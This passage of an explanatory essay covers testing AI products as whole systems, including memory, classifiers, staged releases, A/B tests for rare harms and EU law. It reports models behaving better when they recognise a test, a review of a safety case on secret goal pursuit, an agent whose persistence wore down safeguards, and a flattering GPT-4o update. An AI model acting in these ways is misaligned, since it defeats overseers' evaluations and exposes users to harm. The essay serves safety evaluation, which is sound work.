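The test account should have memory that the product's own memory system has built up from months of varied conversations. Testers who paste three facts into a prompt won't learn what the system would have stored, summarized or forgotten. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that something stored in passing may be treated as established knowledge in later conversations. If background software updates the memory overnight, testers who send three months of messages in an hour may never trigger it, so they have to wait or advance the product's clock.

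Some test conversations must be long enough to trigger compaction, and the tests should include warning signs that appear early in a conversation, late in one, and across separate conversations. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend evaluating the whole interaction, since each reply can look acceptable while the danger grows. A second model can play the user, though people in distress may write quite differently from a model imitating them.

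The test also needs the live product's tools and system prompt, including any instructions that vary with the user's age or country. The tools should return realistic results but run in a closed environment where they can't send real emails or payments.

Finally, testers have to check what the product does after each flag. A test that stops at the classifier's score would count a detection as a success even if the hotline never appeared. For a safeguard that relies on people, testers should record whether a reviewer received the case, how long the review took and whether the alert reached a parent. They should also run this test on a busy day, because reviews are faster when the queue is empty.

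### How long a result lasts

A test result may no longer hold if the model, system prompt, memory system, set of tools or classifier thresholds change. In the invented example, switching on memory adds 0.1 points of harm to a model trained without the engagement reward and 2.1 points to one trained with it. A memory test run before the reward was added is therefore a poor guide to the product afterwards, even though the memory system itself hasn't changed.

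Carlucci and colleagues describe a similar problem with new models, using a different method that examines how ordinary work can wear down safeguards. They point out that an upgrade can change an agent's behavior overnight, while its monitors work as before and are still calibrated to the old model.

Configuration control, which means recording the exact version of every component and tracking every change, makes this problem manageable. Each test result should include this record so that the company can compare the tested configuration with the live one and see whether the result still applies. At xAI, automatically comparing Grok's live instructions with the approved ones might have caught the outdated lines within minutes.

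Repeating every test after every change is rarely possible. If a product has ten components and teams change each one once a month, the product's configuration changes every three days on average. An STPA-style diagram can show which controls depend on the changed component. The company could rerun the tests for those controls immediately and the full set on a regular schedule. It also has to update the list of configurations. *Better Safe Than Sorry! Automated Identification of Functionality-Breaking Security-Configuration Rules* (2023) used pairwise tests on security rules and found that adding or removing a rule requires a new set of tests.

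A configuration can also change without an update. An assistant's memory keeps growing, so test results from accounts with one month of history may not apply to the same users two years later.

### What the system cards of 2026 cover

A system card is a report an AI company publishes about a new model's abilities and safety. Despite the name, Anthropic's 2026 cards mainly assess the model, with some results for the product. The April card for Claude Mythos Preview covers catastrophic risks, cybersecurity skills, alignment, the model's welfare and users' experiences. Anthropic gave that model only to a limited set of partners, so there was no general consumer release to test.

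The later card for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes both standard evaluations of the model and the claude.ai test in which the system prompt's safety instructions helped. Anthropic also reported results for single requests and longer exchanges separately. The model did worse than Mythos 5 on single harmful requests but about as well in longer exchanges, so reporting only one of these results would have been misleading.

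The claude.ai test is a step toward testing the whole product, but it changes only one component, comparing the model with and without the system prompt. Anthropic would need to test all four combinations of prompt and memory, with and without each, to find out whether the prompt protects a user with a year of memories as well as a user with none.

In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic applied its results on malicious attacks to a second product, writing "and by extension Fable 5." Fable adds classifiers to the same underlying model. The inference is reasonable if the classifiers only block content, but less reliable if they send flagged queries to a different model, as some of Anthropic's safeguards do, because that model has different weaknesses.

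Readers of a safety document can't always tell which system the company assessed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers could not determine whether the "AI model" in the argument was the language model alone or also included long-term memory, tools and guardrails. They recommend that companies describe the assessed system, say how long the argument remains valid and explain what would invalidate it. Six people spent about four person-months on the review, including time on questions that such a description could have answered.

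### Objections to testing the whole product

One objection is that this testing is expensive. Detecting the interaction in the example takes 8,000 conversations, or 800,000 replies if each conversation contains 100. Generating that many is a small expense for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Reading them costs more, because an automatic judge makes mistakes and experts have to check its work. If a classifier or judge marked 5 percent of the conversations as possibly harmful, experts would have to read those 400 and a sample of the rest, which might take a small team a week or two. Training extra versions of the model is probably the largest expense, so a company would do it only for rewards that STPA or earlier incidents give it reason to suspect.

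A harder problem is that nobody can test a combination they haven't imagined. Someone at the rental car company would have had to think of ferries. STPA helps by starting from the loss and working backwards. An analyst who asks how a parked car could move with its engine off might think of tow trucks, trailers and ferries. But analysts can still leave a component out of the drawing. Two teams could draw the product separately and compare the results, and testers could add random configurations and unscripted conversations. Some combinations will still appear only after launch.

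Models may also recognize that they are in a test and behave better than they would with real users. Kasneci and Kasneci caution that good behavior under one form of oversight may not carry over to another. Suppose recognizing the test halves the harm rate in all four configurations of the example. The interaction falls from 2.0 points to 1.0, and detecting it takes about 4,100 conversations per configuration instead of 2,000. The company would still find the conflict with a larger test, but would underestimate the harm.

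The error is larger if the model recognizes tests more easily in some configurations than in others. An account with a year of believable memories looks more like a real user's than an empty one does, so the model might recognize the test and behave more safely only when memory is off. Testers would then blame memory for harm that the model also causes without it. They can reduce this risk by using realistic messages in every configuration and by replaying real conversations from consenting users, with the same ordinary chat history visible whether the memory system is on or off. If the model can still distinguish tests from real use, testers can measure the error only by observing its behavior with real users.

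## Finding conflicts after launch

Real users do things that no test includes. They keep the same account for years, combine features in unexpected ways and turn to a chatbot when they are most distressed. On a social network, they also change what they post in response to the ranker. A company can learn from this behavior by releasing a change to some users first, if it decides in advance what to measure and what result would make it stop the release.

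### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small group, such as its own staff or 1 percent of users, and expands access only if nothing goes wrong. If a harm affects a share p of users, the chance that a group of n users includes at least one case is:

Chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a harm affects 1 in 10,000 users, the chance that a group includes at least one affected user is about 10 percent for 1,000 users and 95 percent for 30,000. Someone still has to notice the case, so small rollout stages work best for failures that are frequent or easy to recognize.

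OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a staged internal release of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use, then paused access because it saw unwanted behavior that its tests had missed. It turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and restored limited access.

Earlier models usually stopped when they met an obstacle, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI wanted that persistence, but the persistence also weakened safeguards designed around single actions, which fits the definition of a component conflict. The company concluded that tests should be about as long as real sessions and judge the whole sequence of actions. It also found that its models retained instructions less well in long sessions.

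OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor. It gave no rates, and known failures are an easier test than new ones. The several weeks of renewed use without a serious incident are better evidence, though they reveal little about how a consumer chatbot would treat people in crisis.

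### Why an ordinary A/B test misses a rare harm

An A/B test too small to reveal that a rare harm has doubled can still show a clear gain in engagement. Suppose a company gives 10,000 users a new version and keeps another 10,000 on the old one. The old version harms one of its users and the new version harms two. The new version also brings more people back the next day.

| | Old version | New version |
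|---|---|---|
| Users in the test | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Users who return the next day | 5,000 | 5,300 |
| Expected number of users harmed | 1 | 2 |

A gain in return visits this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 tests. The harm, however, amounts to three expected cases among 20,000 people. In about 39 percent of such tests, the new version would show no more cases than the old one, and the team would report higher engagement and no sign of harm.

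The company would need about 235,000 users in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the doubling, according to the formula used for tests before launch. If the company missed the doubling and launched the new version to a billion users, 100,000 more people would be harmed.

Large companies often run several A/B tests on the same users at once, which lets them look for conflicts. If two tests each assign half of the users at random, a quarter of the users get each of the four combinations, just as when two components are tested in every on/off combination before launch.

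*Multi-Experiment Analysis* (2026) describes a tool that analyzes overlapping experiments together. In one case, the standard reports credited three machine-learning models equally for a result, but the tool showed that one of them was mainly responsible. In another, two experiments appeared to be causing damage, but the main cause was a platform migration. The tool found no material interaction between a different migration and the dozens of experiments it touched. The same analysis would work for a measure of harm, given enough cases.

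### Safety limits that can stop a launch

A guardrail metric is one that a launch must not worsen, even if the main metric improves. How well it protects a product depends largely on whether a test must show harm or show its absence. *Neutral Is Not Free* (2026), by Alcain, Kang and colleagues at Meta, examines launches that should leave a product's metrics unchanged, such as code migrations. According to the paper, most testing platforms approve such a launch if the result is statistically compatible with no effect. A small, noisy test passes this rule easily because it can hardly detect anything, while a very large one may fail over a trivial difference.

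They propose a different measure:

Expected loss = chance that the change does harm × average size of the harm if it does

When a test measures an effect of exactly zero, the expected loss is about 0.4 times the standard error (the typical size of the test's random error). Alcain and colleagues block a launch if the expected loss is above 1 percent of the metric, and ask people to review it if the loss is from 0.3 to 1 percent. The table applies both rules to three such tests.

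| Standard error | Expected loss | Usual rule | Expected-loss rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.2% | Launch | Launch |
| 1% | 0.4% | Launch | Review |
| 3% | 1.2% | Launch | Block |

Suppose each version harms one person in the test of 20,000 users. The measured difference is zero, but the standard error is about 140 percent of the old version's harm rate, so the expected loss is a 56 percent rise in harm. The formula is only approximate for counts this small, but blocking the launch would be reasonable because the team has learned almost nothing about the harm.

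The researchers chose their thresholds to match the decisions of an expert committee, which had approved 14 of 17 past experiments for launch and blocked the other three. When they predicted each decision from the other 16, their predictions matched all 14 approvals and two of the three blocks. Three blocked launches are too few to establish that the thresholds are right.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) sets a stricter standard. The team has to show that no guardrail metric has worsened by more than a set margin, and no metric may be significantly worse. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to launch, but it requires very large tests for rare harms. Showing that a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 users has not risen by more than a fifth would take about 3 million users in each group. A company could instead track a more common warning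 sign, such as the share of crisis conversations without a referral, if it has checked that the sign rises with the harm.

Some limits allow exceptions. In the recommender system that *AgentX* (2026) describes, a severe decline in a guardrail metric blocks a change, while a moderate decline sends it to human reviewers, who can still approve it if its benefit is large enough. This is sensible for many metrics, but it also lets a company knowingly trade safety for growth. A written record of each exception would show what the reviewers expected.

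### A group kept without the feature

Some effects take longer to appear than an A/B test usually lasts. To detect them, a company can withhold a feature from a random group of users, called a holdout, for months or years. For example, it could compare users who have a year of stored memories with users whose assistant never had long-term memory.

A holdout can also reveal the combined effect of many small changes. Suppose a company makes 20 launches in a year and each raises the rate of a harm by 2 percent, too little for any single test to detect. Together they raise it by 49 percent. If the rate began at 1 in 10,000, a holdout of a million users who received none of the launches would have about 100 cases, compared with 149 in an equally large group that received all of them. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so the company would know that the year's launches had increased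 the harm, but it wouldn't know which ones were responsible.

On social networks, a holdout understates a new ranker's effect because the people in it still see posts written to suit that ranker. Comparing the ranker with a chronological feed understates its effect for the same reason. A company should also use holdouts to withhold features such as memory or a new ranking formula, not safeguards.

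### Measuring harm without counting flags

All of these methods need a measure of harm that doesn't depend on the component under suspicion. The number of messages a classifier flags is convenient but fails this requirement. This invented example doesn't include false alarms.

| | Dangerous conversations | Flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier catches 90% | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Weakened classifier catches 60% | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
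| Weakened classifier, and more danger | 1,200 | 720 | 480 |

Between the first row and the last, flags fall by 20 percent while dangerous conversations rise by 20 percent. A team that treated flags as a measure of harm would mistake this for an improvement. It would also penalize anyone who improved the classifier, because a better classifier flags more.

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) uses the title term for failures during which every measurement in use looks normal. By Bajaj's count, 53 percent of 36 verifiable public incidents were of this kind. The incidents are one researcher's collection, and public incidents are not a random sample of failures, so the share for AI products in general could be quite different.

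A better measure is prevalence. To estimate it, the company draws a random sample of views or conversations, including those with low classifier scores, and reviewers label them without seeing the scores. The company can sample high-scoring items more heavily and correct for this in the calculation, as long as every item has some chance of selection. For a feed, the company should sample views rather than posts so that the estimate includes the ranker's effect.

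In the earlier example of a ranker that boosts violations, prevalence rose from 0.10 to 0.50 percent. Detecting that rise would usually take about 3,000 views from before the change and as many from after it. Detecting a rise from 0.10 to 0.12 percent would take about 430,000 from each period. Sampling chatbot conversations also means reading private messages, so a company might ask for consent or remove identifying details first. An automatic judge could reduce how much people have to read, but if it shares the classifier's weaknesses, it will miss the same cases.

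### Incident reports and rollback

Complaints from users, doctors and journalists can reveal failures that nobody thought to measure. The number of complaints is a poor measure of how often a failure happens, because people who enjoy flattery don't complain about it and news coverage prompts more reports. A company can use each credible report to write a new test and search for similar cases.

When the harm is serious, the company needs to roll back to an earlier version. This is quicker if it has kept that version ready and decided beforehand what would trigger a rollback. Rolling back one component at a time would help identify the cause, but if people are in danger, it is better to roll them all back at once and investigate afterwards on test accounts.

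Restoring the old software doesn't remove everything the faulty version left behind. An assistant may have stored misleading memories, and the experiments with agents' notes showed that these can change later behavior even when the model stays the same. The company may therefore have to review or delete what the product stored while the faulty version was live.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), can require companies to make some of these checks. Its strictest rules cover "very large" platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these services to assess systemic risks from their design or functioning every year, and also before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

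The law lists both recommender systems and content moderation systems as factors in this assessment, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. It doesn't require companies to test the two together, but a company that had tested them only separately would struggle to show that it had assessed the service as a whole.

Article 35 requires companies to reduce the risks they find, and its list of possible measures includes testing and adapting recommender systems. The version of the law published by the Council of the EU sets out several ways to check their work:

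- An independent auditor examines each company's compliance at least once a year, at the company's expense.
- Regulators can ask a platform to explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them.
- Approved researchers can request data to study systemic risks and the effect of safeguards.
- Very large platforms must offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

The last rule lets outside testers switch off one component, profiling. They could run the same accounts with and without it and compare how much harmful material the accounts receive in each case.

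So far, the companies' own assessments contain little of this evidence. The advocacy groups Liberties and EPD found that companies list many safeguards but give no baseline figures or estimates of what would have happened without them.

On November 6, 2026, for example, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's "For You" feed breached the Digital Services Act because of "rabbit holes," in which the feed keeps recommending similar videos about subjects such as sadness or body image. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* covers both TikTok's risk assessment and its safeguards.

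TikTok has a component meant to avoid showing a series of similar videos that break no rules but may be harmful in large numbers. But Isola (2026) reports in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that TikTok supported its rating of the remaining risk with counts of videos it had removed for breaking rules. Those counts don't measure whether users still receive long runs of permitted videos on the same theme. A better measure would be the share of users who receive such runs with the component on and with it off.

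In February, the European Commission made a preliminary finding against TikTok's addictive design. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), in *Addictive design on online platforms*, call this the first enforcement action aimed at a platform's harmful architecture, and add that a US jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design in March. In July, the Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) that Meta had not adequately assessed the risks of features including its recommender systems. The EU findings are preliminary, so the companies can still contest them. If the Commission confirms them in a final decision, it can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

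The same duties will soon apply to ChatGPT. The European Commission designated it a very large search engine on August 31, 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It is unclear how far the duties extend beyond search. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that the chat function could count as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess. If it doesn't, conflicts between memory and crisis safeguards could fall largely outside these rules.

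Article 55 of the EU's AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act to put the Commission's AI Office in charge of most AI products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If such a product is part of a very large platform or search engine, regulators start with the DSA's risk assessments and audits.

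Regulators need the company's consent to use information obtained under one of these laws to enforce the other. Those who examine a model and those who examine the product around it may therefore lack each other's evidence, much like the teams inside a company.

The AI Act also excludes testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service, according to the text in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws. The Act may therefore not cover an internal trial like OpenAI's, although regulators could argue that using a model for the company's own work puts it into service.

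The amendment bans AI systems that can foreseeably and reproducibly create sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. These can include refusal training, prompts, classifiers and abuse detection, and they must demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. For this one narrow harm, the standard depends on the product's results, so a provider could not meet it by showing only that its classifier works well alone.

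### Who can stop a launch

A bad test result helps only if someone has the authority to act on it. Article 41 of the DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to have compliance staff who are independent of the operating teams and can take concerns directly to management, but it doesn't give those staff the power to stop a launch.

Little public evidence shows that safety teams have and use that power. OpenAI's pause in 2026 shows that a company will sometimes stop using a model because of its behavior. But OpenAI doesn't say who ordered the pause, and the pause affected a limited internal release, not a commercial product. The committee that Alcain and colleagues studied blocked three launches, but these were technical changes, and the paper doesn't identify the metric at stake.

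By contrast, OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, and Meta limited how much revenue its ad-vetting team could cost the company. OpenAI later promised to let behavioral problems block a launch. A documented case in which it did so, even though this slowed its growth, would be much stronger evidence than the promise.

The lack of known cases in which a safety team stopped a launch is only weak evidence that safety teams have no power, because companies seldom announce a product they decided not to release. Companies could publish yearly counts of launches they blocked, delayed or reversed for safety reasons, without revealing the products.

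A safety team with a veto will tend to block too much if it takes the blame for harm but gets no credit for useful features, and a delay can hold back improvements that would have protected people. Product teams have the opposite incentive. One compromise is to let the safety team's block stand unless a named executive overrules it in writing and states how much harm they expect. Auditors could then compare those estimates with the prevalence of harm the company measured after launch.
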